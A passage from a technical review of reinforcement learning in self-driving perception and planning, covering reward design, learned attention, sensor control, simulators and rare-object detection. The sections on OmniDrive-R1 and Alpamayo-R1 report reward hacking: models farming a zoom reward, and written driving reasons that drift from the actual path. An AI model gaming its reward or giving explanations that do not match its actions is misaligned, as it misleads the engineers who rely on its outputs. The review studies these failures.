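A reward also may not penalize errors in distance. *Robo3D-VLM* (2026) describes a model that outputs 3D positions for robots. When its reward was based only on positions in the camera image, accuracy in the image barely changed (74.6% instead of 75.0%), but accuracy in 3D fell by 19.4 points. With such a reward for a car, a pedestrian placed at 30 m would count as correct even if the person is 20 m away along the same camera ray.

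A reward that counts objects can give rare classes very little weight. If the training data contain 1,000 cars and ten wheelchair users, finding ten more cars adds as much reward as finding every wheelchair user. Weighting by class, as Pinto and colleagues do, or averaging over classes, as AutoReg3D does, reduces this problem. Neither method helps with rare objects that share a class with common ones, such as an overturned truck among ordinary trucks.

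Like AP, these rewards give no extra weight to a pedestrian in the car's path, so tuning a detector more closely to AP will not correct that. Engineers could instead weight each object by its distance or its effect on the planned route. Pinto and colleagues suggest tuning a robot's perception for successful grasps, and the equivalent for a car would be a reward for safe driving.

However, more detailed rewards can make training less stable. Tripathy and Krishnan first gave their box-revising model a reward with six parts and 15 adjustable settings. The parts partly cancelled each other out, which made the gradients so noisy that training became unstable. Training stabilised when they used only the IoU of the final box and a small bonus for valid output.

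Detectors that write their boxes as text or tokens are also slow, because they generate each token only after the one before it. AutoReg3D needs 300 tokens for 30 objects and takes 0.5 to 1 second per scene. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 14 m in that time, compared with about 0.2 m in the 16 ms that PointPillars needed. The NVIDIA model's text format is even longer than AutoReg3D's, with more than 160 characters for the nine numbers of a single box. For now, such models are better suited to labelling recorded data than to detecting objects in a moving car.

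## Learning where to look and how to set the sensor

A detector's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so engineers often shrink camera frames before detection. Shrinking removes detail the detector could have used, which matters most for distant objects. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 m tall and 100 m away is 17 pixels tall in the image. Shrinking the frame from 0.92 to 0.11 megapixels leaves about 6 pixels. As a compromise, a policy trained with reinforcement learning can choose which parts of the scene to process at full resolution. Other policies adjust the sensor itself.

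### One detailed window per frame

In *A Computer Vision-Based Attention Generator using DQN* (2021), Chipka, Zeng and colleagues at General Motors trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to place one high-resolution window in each frame. Their system shrinks the frame to 0.11 megapixels and runs the detector YOLOv5 on it. The DQN uses the detector's internal features to estimate a value for each possible column and each possible row of the window's centre. The system then cuts a 0.11-megapixel window from the original frame, centred on the highest-valued column and row, runs the detector on it, and merges the two sets of boxes.

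The reward is 1 if the window increases the number of correctly detected objects, 0 if the number stays the same and −1 if it falls. The training images, from the Berkeley Deep Drive collection of road scenes, are unrelated to one another, so Chipka and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which makes the DQN's training target equal to the immediate reward. This is close to supervised learning, because a program could try every window on a labelled image and record which ones help.

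The baseline ran the detector once on the whole frame at 0.25 megapixels. The window and the small frame together had slightly fewer pixels (0.22 megapixels) but took slightly longer to process, because the detector ran twice. This still took less than half as long as processing the full-resolution frame. For vehicles, the window closed nearly half of the accuracy gap between the baseline and full resolution. Accuracy was about the same as the baseline for traffic lights and lower for pedestrians and bicycles. AP over all classes still rose, because the average gave more weight to common classes.

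This pattern results from the reward, which counts every object equally. Most objects in the dataset are vehicles, so the DQN learned to place the window near the centre of the image along the horizon, where distant vehicles tend to be. Pedestrians and cyclists are more often at the sides, where the detector now had less than half as many pixels as in the baseline. A window fixed at the centre did fairly well, though not as well as the DQN's, and a randomly placed one did only slightly better than the small frame alone.

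Chipka and colleagues suggest using a map to switch between agents, for example to one trained on pedestrians when the car approaches a crosswalk. They did not test this, and it would not help with a person who crosses somewhere else.

### Choosing several patches at once

Uzkent, Yeh and Ermon (2019), in *Efficient Object Detection in Large Images using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the image into patches and let a policy choose any number of them in one step. The policy receives only a small version of the image. A fine detector processes the chosen patches at full resolution, and a coarse detector processes the others at low resolution. For a patch with $N$ labelled objects, the accuracy part of the reward is

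$$N\,\big(\text{recall}_{\text{fine}} - \text{recall}_{\text{coarse}} - 0.05\big)$$

If a patch contains four pedestrians, and the fine detector finds three of them while the coarse detector finds one, choosing that patch adds 4 × (0.75 − 0.25 − 0.05) = 1.8 to the reward. Each chosen patch also subtracts 0.5 divided by the number of patches. Uzkent and colleagues trained the policy with a policy gradient.

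On satellite images, the system used full resolution for 31.5% of the area and cut the time per image from 3.2 to 1.5 seconds, while average precision (AP) fell only from 39.0 to 38.1. The system was also tested on Caltech Pedestrian, a set of street images filmed from a car, with nine patches per image. The coarse detector's images were shrunk by a factor of five in each direction.

| Patches at full resolution | AP | Recall | Time per image |
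|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21.2 | 46.3 | 90 ms |
| 44%, chosen at random | 30.9 | 62.1 | 248 ms |
| 44%, by the coarse detector's confidence | 34.0 | 63.9 | 250 ms |
| 44%, chosen by the policy | 61.7 | 74.1 | 270 ms |
| All | 64.7 | 74.7 | 450 ms |

The policy clearly beat both simpler rules. Uzkent and colleagues did not test it against a fixed pattern, such as always choosing the patches along the horizon, which the General Motors results suggest would be a stronger competitor. They also tested a sharper coarse scan, with images shrunk only by a factor of two in each direction. This scan replaced most of the zooming, and the policy chose just 6.6% of the patches and reached an AP of 64.4 in about the same time (267 ms).

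The reward also determines how likely an object must be before a closer look is worthwhile. With nine patches, choosing each one subtracts 0.5/9, or about 0.056, from the reward. Suppose a patch may contain one pedestrian whom only the fine detector can find. Finding the pedestrian adds 0.95, so choosing the patch raises the expected reward only if the probability that the pedestrian is there is above 0.056/0.95, or about 6%. A policy that maximises this reward will skip places where pedestrians are rarer than that, unless the small image contains some clue.

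### Driving models that request a closer view

Newer systems give this choice to a vision-language model that also plans the driving. In *DriveAgent-R1*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) start their model with only the front camera's image. The model can answer directly or first request another camera view, an enlarged region, a depth map or a 3D detector's output. They trained it with GRPO, giving extra reward for using these tools only if the answer was more accurate than the average answer without them by a set margin.

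DriveAgent-R1 predicts the car's speed changes and turns over the next eight seconds. On an internal dataset of difficult scenes, a version whose only tool was requesting other camera views scored 44.4% for accuracy. A similarly trained model that always received all six views scored 43.1%, and one with only the front view scored 42.7%. With all its tools, DriveAgent-R1 scored 45.4%, but it chose correctly between answering directly and using tools in only 68.5% of cases. It took 6.7 seconds per answer on average. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 90 m in that time, so the extra view would come too late to help the car avoid a pedestrian who steps into the road.

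A reward for looking can also lead to reward hacking. In *OmniDrive-R1* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the model earns a reward when the region it enlarges matches the label it gave that region, according to a separate image-text network. To stop the model from collecting this reward by zooming repeatedly, Zhang and colleagues multiply it by a further factor $\lambda$ for each additional zoom:

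$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{E} \text{sim}_t\,\lambda^{t-1}$$

Here $E$ is the number of zooms and $\text{sim}_t$ is the match at zoom $t$. If every match scores 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, five zooms earn 0.58 instead of 1.5. Each extra zoom still adds to the reward, and a match on an irrelevant parked car earns as much as an equally good match on a pedestrian. The second training stage, on driving questions, drops this reward and relies on correct answers and valid formatting.

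### Setting the camera for the detector

Exposure involves a trade-off between blur and noise. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cyclist who crosses 10 m ahead at 5 m/s moves 500 pixels per second in the image, or 5 pixels during a 10 ms exposure. A 2.5 ms exposure reduces the blur to 1.25 pixels, but the camera must amplify the signal four times as much to keep the same brightness, which also amplifies the noise. Ordinary automatic exposure aims for a certain average brightness, whether or not this helps the detector.

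Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, trained a network to set exposure and amplification for object detection in simulated driving scenes. A search program tries four variations of the network's settings, and the one that gives the best detections becomes a training target. This is trial and selection rather than reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The method reached an mAP of 32.5 at normal noise, compared with 30.3 for average-brightness exposure, and 28.9 compared with 24.5 at the highest noise level. These gains do not come from exposure alone, because the camera hardware was also optimised separately for each method. An off-the-shelf camera with learned exposure reached 31.8 at normal noise but only 23.4 at the highest level, below the 24.5 for average-brightness exposure on optimised hardware.

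Reinforcement learning has also controlled exposure, though for other purposes. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) uses it to capture photographs with a wide range of brightness, and *Efficient Camera Exposure Control for Visual Odometry via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to help a robot estimate its own motion from images.

After exposure, an image signal processor turns the raw sensor values into a picture through steps such as white balance and sharpening. In *AdaptiveISP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a policy chooses these steps one at a time, along with their settings, for each image. The reward for each step is how much it reduces a fixed detector's error, minus penalties, including one for computing time. In noisy low-light images, the policy often removed the colour, which made the pictures less pleasant to look at but helped the detector. A car that uses the same image to read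 traffic lights might need the colour, so the policy's reward would have to include that task.

On a set of low-light photographs, detection on the camera's ordinary images reached an mAP of 55.6 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A fixed sequence of processing steps tuned for detection raised this to 70.1, and the adaptive policy reached 71.4. Almost all of the gain therefore came from tuning the processing for the detector, and adapting it to each image added 1.3 points. On 141 low-light driving images, the policy scored 70.1, against 69.8 for the tuned fixed sequence and 70.9 for another method that adjusts only the settings. The policy was slightly ahead of both when the score also included stricter IoU thresholds. A strong time penalty reduced processing time on the low-light photographs from 14.7 to 9.2 ms and lowered the score by 1.5 points.

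### Aiming lidar and radar

A lidar uses 10 to 100 W, compared with 1 to 5 W for a typical car camera, according to *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (Shoouri, Tavakoli Taba and Kim, 2025). The paper's network predicts from past frames where objects will be, so the lidar can scan those regions densely and the rest sparsely. Shoouri and colleagues report energy savings of over 65% with about the same detection accuracy. That would save about 8 W on the 12 W lidar used in nuScenes, which is little compared with the power needed to move a car. The method also requires a lidar that can switch individual beams on and off. Shoouri and colleagues made the choice of beams differentiable, so they could train the network with ordinary gradients, without reinforcement learning.

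Using past frames to choose where to scan works less well for new objects, because they don't appear in those frames. *CARE* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 4,148 first appearances of objects in nuScenes. It divided the lidar's field of view into 16,384 directions and kept only the points in the directions that each scanning policy chose. A history-based policy that scanned 35% of the directions kept 93% of the full scan's recall over all objects, but only 70% for objects in their first labelled frame. The full scan found only 24.5% of those new objects.

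The paper's rule, CARE, reserves 30% of the scanning budget for objects that the camera has detected but the tracker is not yet following. The table compares other policies' recall with CARE's, in percentage points, when each policy could scan 10% of the directions.

| Policy | New objects | All objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Past tracks only | −5.2 | +0.8 |
| Tracks, plus places with uncertain detections | −3.5 | +1.0 |
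| Beams nearest the horizon | −2.0 | −17.4 |
| Tracks, plus every camera detection | tied | +0.1 |
| Learned scoring of directions | tied | −2.4 |

The learned policy did not beat the hand-written rule. Even perfect forecasts of the tracked objects' positions raised recall for new objects by at most 0.5 points, but information from another sensor helped. When a pedestrian ran out from behind a parked vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA, CARE detected the person at about 15 m and braked in all five runs. The history-based policy detected the person at 11.9 m and braked in three. None of the runs ended in a collision. The simulated camera detections came from the true positions, so a real detector would probably do worse.

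In *SparseRadNet*, Wu, Meuter and colleagues (2024) trained a network to select the parts of a car radar's raw signal that are most useful for detecting objects. This reduces processing but not measurement, because the radar has already scanned the scene. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning divided a radar's limited time among several tracked targets better than hand-written rules, but the work is not specific to cars. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) recommends switching a car's sensors according to conditions, for instance by relying mainly on radar in poor visibility. *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) describes a learned policy for such switching, which picks one camera or lidar at a time to track boats in a harbour.

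### Hazards outside the chosen regions

If the policy does not choose a region, a good detector gets no chance to examine it closely. Let $s$ be the probability that the policy chooses the region containing an object. The probability of detecting the object is then

$$P = s\,p_{\text{fine}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{coarse}}$$

Suppose the detector finds 95% of distant pedestrians at full resolution and 40% at low resolution. If the policy views a crosswalk at full resolution 90% of the time, the system detects 89.5% of the distant pedestrians there. If it views the edge of a motorway at full resolution 10% of the time, the system detects 45.5% of them. Improving the full-resolution detection rate from 95% to 99% raises the motorway figure only to 45.9%.

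Training data can make such neglect worse. In *FocusDrive* (2026), which trains a driving model to focus on relevant objects, 84.4% of the labelled focus objects are vehicles, 2.9% are pedestrians, 0.1% are bicycles and only 0.04% are "other". A model can score well on average on such data while almost never focusing on an animal or fallen cargo.

The usual safeguard is to run a coarse scan of the whole scene at all times, as all the systems above that choose image patches or lidar directions do in some form. This helps catch large, nearby objects, but high resolution is needed mainly for small and distant ones. On Caltech Pedestrian, the low-resolution scan alone had a recall of 46.3%, compared with 74.7% at full resolution. The policy also uses the coarse scan to choose where to look, so an object too faint to appear there cannot prompt a closer look. A sparse lidar scan may miss a small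 object entirely. In tests by Gong and colleagues, using the reserve for a fixed, evenly spread pattern gave worse results than having no reserve.

When the camera failed during a test on a real vehicle, CARE relied on past tracks. New objects then received as few as 1 to 5 scanning directions, compared with 117 to 123 for those that appeared in regions already being scanned densely. Every policy missed several objects that appeared close to the vehicle or from the side.

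Designers can also forbid the policy from neglecting certain areas. Gong and colleagues tested a version of CARE that scans receding or stationary objects less densely, but only beyond a guard distance that grows with the car's speed $v$ in metres per second:

$$d = 2\,(2 + 2v)$$

At 50 km/h this is about 60 m. Without the guard, recall within 20 m fell by 1.8 points at the smallest budget. The rule protects only objects that the car is already tracking. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) proposes guiding perception by probing the planner with hypothetical objects. The car could then look more closely at places where an undetected pedestrian would change its path, even if pedestrians are rarely there.

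## Driving policies trained by reinforcement learning on top of perception

A car's actions change what its sensors record next, and recordings of human driving contain few examples of recovery from errors. At 50 km/h, a heading error of 1° moves the car sideways by 0.24 m each second, or about 1 m in four seconds. Labels can give a detector the right answer for every frame, but a recording doesn't show what to do in a position the human driver never reached. This is why reinforcement learning has a larger role in driving than in detection. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitation is still more common and describes reinforcement learning as most useful for teaching a policy to recover from its own errors.

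Imitation training is usually open-loop. It compares the policy's planned path with the recorded one, and the plan doesn't affect the next input. In closed-loop training, a simulator carries out the plan and produces new sensor data from the car's new position. A good open-loop score is weak evidence of good closed-loop driving. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, tested several policies both ways. DrivoR scored 93.7 out of 100 on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM, but in closed loop it failed 217 of 433 scenes, mostly by leaving its route or the road. Their own policy, Lao Siji, scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and failed about 35. Part of the difference in failures arose because Lao Siji had been trained on other scenes from the same collection.

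### RAD, stage by stage

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based policy in three stages, starting from 2,000 hours of human driving that they labelled automatically. Several of them worked at Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of driving systems.

The first stage trains perception. An encoder places features from all cameras on a bird's-eye-view grid. From this grid, an "agent head" predicts the position, heading, size, speed and possible future paths of other road users, and a "map head" predicts lanes, road edges and traffic signals. Both heads learn from labels, as an ordinary detector does.

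The second stage freezes these parts and trains a planning head to imitate human drivers. The head receives the features of each road user and map element, plus features from a separate image encoder trained with it. Gao and colleagues separated the two stages because the goals of perception and planning can conflict.

The third stage adds reinforcement learning. The team chose 4,305 recordings of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and rebuilt each one with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which a computer can quickly render from new viewpoints. The policy trained in 3,968 of these scenes and was tested in the other 337. Every half second, the policy chooses how far to move forward and sideways, and the simulator moves the car and renders new camera images for the next choice. Other road users repeat their recorded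 movements.

Four events give a negative reward and end the drive: hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed obstacle, straying too far from the human driver's path, and turning too far from the human driver's heading. The first counts against the choice of speed and the other three against the steering. The action that caused a collision may lie several steps back, so the training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), spreads the reward over earlier actions:

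$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the network's estimate of the return from state $s$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly a penalty's effect shrinks for earlier actions. Suppose a collision gives a reward of −1, $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9 and all the estimated returns are 0. An action taken three steps (1.5 seconds) before the collision then gets an advantage of −0.9³ = −0.73, and training makes it less likely.

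This signal was too sparse on its own. With PPO alone, the policy collided in 24.9% of the test scenes, slightly more than after imitation. Gao and colleagues therefore added objectives that indicate how the policy's actions should change. For example, after a collision with something ahead, training makes all slower actions more likely.

With these additions and one imitation step for every four reinforcement learning steps, RAD collided in 30 of the 337 test scenes (8.9%). The same network trained only by imitation collided in 22.9%, and VADv2, an earlier imitation-trained policy, in 27.0%. Without imitation in the third stage, RAD collided in 14.3% and strayed 45% further from the human path than the imitation-only policy. The reward for avoiding moving road users mattered most. Without it, the collision rate was 23.8%, so rewards for staying close to the human path did not teach the policy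 to avoid traffic.

These rates come from scenes chosen because they were dangerous, so they don't predict crash rates on the road. The replayed traffic also distorts them. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind cannot react and may run into it. RAD's added objectives then make acceleration more likely, although a real driver behind it would probably have braked.

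### Alpamayo and AlpaGym

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models. They take in camera video and text and output a planned path with a written reason for it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first of them. After supervised training, NVIDIA tuned a small version with GRPO on recorded scenes, so this stage was still open-loop. One reward came from a large language model that graded the written reasoning from 0 to 5. Another was 1 if the path matched the reasoning and 0 if it did not. A third penalized the path for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

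| Training | Reasoning grade | Path matches reasoning | Close encounters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| + reward for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| + reward for a safe path | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the explanations but made them match the car's path less often, a mild case of reward hacking. Most of the drop in close encounters came from the reward for a safe path.

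In 2026 NVIDIA released AlpaGym, which adds closed-loop training. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* documentation, the simulator AlpaSim sends camera images to the policy, moves the car along the path the policy returns, and repeats this until the drive ends. AlpaGym then scores the whole drive and updates the policy with GRPO. Unlike training in RAD's simulator, training with AlpaGym can include traffic that reacts to the car, as described in NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

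In a developer guide, NVIDIA suggests starting with this reward: +1 for progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road, and a small penalty for distance from the recorded path. If progress runs from 0 to 1, a policy that completes every route scores higher on average than one that stands still, as long as it collides on fewer than one drive in ten. The weights therefore only make sense as a starting point. A developer who wants a collision to outweigh a thousand successful drives would need a penalty of about 1,000, and collisions would then be too rare for most groups of sampled drives to contain one.

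NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the models, lists AlpaSim scores of 0.73 for Alpamayo 1, 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super. In the 2025 paper, this score is the average number of kilometres between incidents, which are close encounters or departures from the road. If the definition is unchanged, the best model in these simulated scenes averages one incident every 1.5 km, which is less than two minutes of driving at 50 km/h. The versions also differ in size and underlying language model, so the scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

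These models do not run in customers' cars. NVIDIA presents them as teachers for smaller models, which learn to copy their outputs or internal features. It expects the first production vehicles with such models around late 2026 or early 2027, and has driven a test car with Alpamayo-R1 through city traffic without human intervention. Horizon Robotics has also applied this kind of training to real vehicles. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports smoother driving and better perceived safety in city traffic, and a collision rate in simulation 56% lower than that of comparable planners trained by imitation.

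### Which layers the driving reward changes

Whether any of this training affects detection depends on how far the gradient reaches. Let perception turn sensor data $x$ into features $z = f_\theta(x)$, from which the policy chooses an action $a$. For the perception weights $\theta$, the policy gradient contains the term

$$\nabla_\theta \log\pi(a\mid z) = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_z\log\pi(a\mid z)$$

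The last factor shows how strongly the action depends on each feature. Suppose one feature responds to animals at the roadside, and animals almost never affected a drive in training. The factor for this feature is then close to zero, so the driving reward does almost nothing to preserve the feature. But the same weights also produce other features, and updates that improve those can damage this one. If the designers freeze perception, $\theta$ does not change, so these updates cannot damage the feature.

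In RAD, the driving reward changes the planning head and the separate image encoder, while the bird's-eye-view encoder, the agent head and the map head stay frozen. The same camera images should therefore produce the same list of objects before and after reinforcement learning, but the policy can still learn to use image details that the list omits.

RAD-2 trains one network that proposes paths and another that ranks them. Its simulator shifts and rotates the bird's-eye-view features from a recorded drive to match the simulated car's position, which takes much less computation than rendering images. The layers that process images are outside this loop, so any errors they made on the recording remain in the simulation. If they missed a pedestrian behind a van, the pedestrian stays missing even when the simulated car moves to a position with a clear view.

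In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained even less of their network. They froze all 48.3 million weights of an imitation-trained policy and used PPO in AlpaSim to train 0.54 million additional weights in the planner. These weights form low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices that add a correction to a layer's output. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses no driving reward to train perception. A teacher learns by reinforcement learning in an abstract simulator without images, and a camera-based student learns to copy it. The student's perception layers then adapt to real images.

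| System | Changed by the driving reward | Layers that detect objects |
|---|---|---|
| RAD | Planning head, separate image encoder | Frozen |
| RAD-2 | Networks that propose and rank paths | Outside the training loop |
| AXE | Adapters in the planner | Frozen |
| *Scaling Self-Play* | Teacher that receives no images | Trained without the reward |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | No frozen layers named | No separate detector; vision encoder may change |

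NVIDIA's supervised training of Alpamayo-R1 adjusts a policy that includes the vision encoder, and its description of the reinforcement learning stage doesn't mention freezing any part. The AlpaGym documentation doesn't specify which layers of Alpamayo 1.5 the reinforcement learning updates change.

Freezing the perception layers preserves what the detector has learned, but it also prevents training from correcting what the detector misses. If the frozen layers produce the same features for a fallen ladder as for empty road, the planner cannot learn to avoid the ladder, whatever the driving reward. Training the perception layers could fix this, provided the simulator contains ladders and the car sometimes hits them. The network could also learn useful unlabeled cues, such as a pedestrian looking over their shoulder before crossing.

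Because of how the gradient works, reinforcement learning may worsen detection of objects that rarely mattered in training. An object present in one of every 1,000 scenes would appear in about four of RAD's 3,968, and it would affect the reward only if the car came near it. Driving tests are unlikely to reveal the problem because they measure collisions and route-following, mostly in scenes without the rare object. To check for it, engineers would have to rerun the detector's own tests after reinforcement learning, with separate results for each rare class.

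There is evidence of a similar loss of driving skills. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that reinforcement learning on difficult scenes can overfit to them and erase general driving knowledge. Its method trains adapters on the difficult scenes, leaves the original weights unchanged, and reverts to the original policy when the adapters are uncertain.

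Freezing the last layers of a detector does not guarantee that its outputs stay the same if the layers before them change. Lao Siji starts from openpilot, a driver assistance model already in use on the road, and freezes its vision encoder and the layers that output the estimate of the vehicle ahead, but training changes a part of the model between them. Gao and colleagues added a loss that penalises any difference between the new model's other outputs, including the estimate of the vehicle ahead, and the original model's. A team that trains perception with a driving reward could add the same kind of loss, or keep using the ordinary detection loss alongside the reward.

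### What the simulator leaves out or gets wrong

Older work mostly used game-engine simulators such as CARLA. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examines about 100 papers that used CARLA and lists the transfer from simulation to the road as an open problem. Scenes rebuilt from real drives look more realistic, but *PerlAD* (2026) says training in them requires a prohibitive amount of computation and uses a simulator without images instead.

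Realism also varies within a rebuilt scene. Gao and colleagues report that RAD's rendering is weaker for pedestrians, in low light and from views that the original cameras never recorded. Pedestrians are hard to render because their bodies change shape as they walk. If an image encoder is trained on these scenes using the reward, it may learn to recognise pedestrians partly by the blur around them, which is absent on the road. Freezing the perception layers avoids this, but they may detect rendered pedestrians less reliably than real ones, so the planner learns from detections whose errors differ from those on real roads.

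Rendering gets worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. In the tests of *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA excluded any incident more than 4 m from that path. This is little more than the width of a lane, so the results provide little evidence of how the system performs when the car swerves two lanes to avoid an obstacle.

RAD's reward can also miss collisions. It registers a collision with a moving road user when the car's box overlaps that road user's labelled box. If the automatic labelling missed a cyclist, the policy can drive through the cyclist without a penalty. Fixed obstacles don't need labels, because the simulator checks whether the car overlaps the blobs that represent them. A policy that drives without an object list can therefore still depend on one during training.

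A simulator built from recorded drives also contains only what the recording cars encountered. NVIDIA (2026) announced OmniDreams, a model that generates realistic scenes of rare situations to fill these gaps, and *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes generated camera data for the same purpose. Someone still has to decide which rare objects to generate, and the generator may draw them less accurately than common ones.

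Reliance on accidental cues is harder to notice. Gao and colleagues point out that an imitation-trained policy may continue the car's past motion, because this usually matches what the human did next. Closed-loop training penalizes this shortcut when it causes a crash, but it doesn't penalize shortcuts that happen to work in every training scene. For example, a policy could do well in training by learning to brake for lit brake lights, then fail to brake for a stopped truck with its lights off.

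### The dispute over explicit object lists

An end-to-end policy can drive without outputting what it has detected. If the car hits a pedestrian, engineers cannot easily tell whether the policy failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and planned badly, and these two errors need different fixes.

Alpamayo's written reasons are meant to help with this, and Alpamayo 2 Super can also draw boxes in the camera image around the objects it mentions. But the path need not depend on the reasons or the boxes. Even after training with all three rewards, Alpamayo-R1's path did not match the stated reason in 17% of cases, including those where the checking program could not interpret the text.

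A driving system can also use explicit detections to limit a policy's actions directly. In *Lao Siji*, a hand-written rule limits the car's speed according to the estimated distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed the limit, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433. The increase is partly due to their training method, which taught the policy to steer back to its route but never to slow down. Removing the rule might cause fewer additional collisions with a policy that had learned to brake.

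Lao Siji's training also shows that closed-loop practice does not require reinforcement learning. A program with access to the map calculated a path back to the route from each position the policy reached, and the policy learned to copy that path. Failures from leaving the road or the route fell to 16, from 56 for a version trained only on recordings, while front collisions stayed at 15. Correct braking is harder to calculate in replayed traffic, so a reward for avoiding collisions may be more useful there.

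The argument against object lists is that they discard information. A box labelled "pedestrian" does not show that the person is looking at a phone, and an object that fits no class may not get a box at all. Guan and colleagues also describe the boundary between perception and planning as brittle, because detectors may be optimised for scores that have little to do with good driving. Training the detectors requires labels as well. *DriveZero* (2026) instead pretrains its vision layers on web images and driving scenes without labels for specific perception tasks, so it can learn from far more varied images than any labelled driving dataset contains.

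The two positions are compatible in practice, and Guan and colleagues note that many end-to-end systems still produce objects, maps or occupancy as intermediate outputs. RAD's planner receives both the detected objects and the image features, so it may still respond to an obstacle that the detector missed. It is less clear whether an object list can serve as an independent safety check. AXE chooses from 8,192 possible paths and penalises those that overlap a detected object, but Lim and colleagues warn that a path towards an undetected object can pass this filter. The filter and the planner also use the same bird's-eye-view features, so if a pedestrian leaves no trace in those features, neither can account for the pedestrian. A check that could catch this error would need its own network, and preferably its own sensor.

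## Rare and unfamiliar objects

A detector can miss an object that the sensors captured clearly if the object fits none of its classes. Most driving detectors choose from a fixed list, such as car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist, and roads contain many things that are not on it. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites US road-safety figures in which debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

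Some objects, such as strollers, are on the detector's list of classes but have few training examples. Others, such as a sofa in the road, are not on the list and count as out-of-distribution inputs.

### Objects outside the class list

A detector may treat an object outside its training classes as background, because the training loss penalises it for reporting anything unlabelled. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar network that labelled an armchair on the road as "road".

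The detector may also wrongly assign the object to a known class. Nekrasov and colleagues tested a network that labelled a chair on the road as "other vehicle" with high certainty. A car would probably brake for that chair, but its planner might predict that the "vehicle" will drive on. The detector can also switch between classes from one frame to the next as the view changes.

*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes open-set object detection, in which a detector must separate all objects, known and unknown, from the background and mark the unknown ones as unknown.

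High confidence in a wrong class can come from the softmax, the formula that many networks use to turn raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network gives a real truck logits of 12 for truck, 9 for car, 8 for pedestrian and 8 for background. The softmax converts these to a probability of 0.92 for "truck". A wardrobe lying in the road matches every class poorly and gets logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax probability for "truck" is still 0.92, because it depends only on the differences between the logits, not on how low they all are.

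CenterPoint and similar detectors score each class separately, so an unfamiliar object, such as a wardrobe on the road, can score low in every class. If all its scores fall below the detection threshold, the car treats it as empty road.

### Why rare classes learn so little

For the usual classification loss, the gradient for the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

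where $y_k$ is 1 if the object belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. Suppose strollers and adults look alike to a lidar network. Each stroller in the training data pushes the stroller logit up by $1-p$, and each adult pushes it down by $p$. With $n_s$ strollers and $n_a$ adults, the pushes balance when

$$p = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_a}$$

In the nuScenes dataset, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest, according to *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023). At that ratio, $p$ is 0.06%, so the network minimises its loss by almost never reporting the rare class. To do better, it has to learn features that distinguish the two classes, and only the few rare examples train it to do so. Showing rare objects more often and pasting copies of them into other scenes helps classes with a moderate number of examples, but Ma and colleagues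 note that these methods do little for the rarest.

The standard nuScenes benchmark hides this problem because it leaves out strollers and debris and merges children, police officers and construction workers with adults into one pedestrian class. Ma and colleagues retrained detectors on 18 separate classes and grouped the results by the number of labels per class. The table gives mean average precision (mAP).

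| Detector | Over 50,000 labels | 5,000 to 50,000 | Under 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| CCF (cameras and lidar, 2026) | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D (cameras and lidar, 2025) | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| Late fusion of CenterPoint and Co-DINO | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |
| Late fusion with correct camera boxes | 85.9 | 73.9 | 73.6 |

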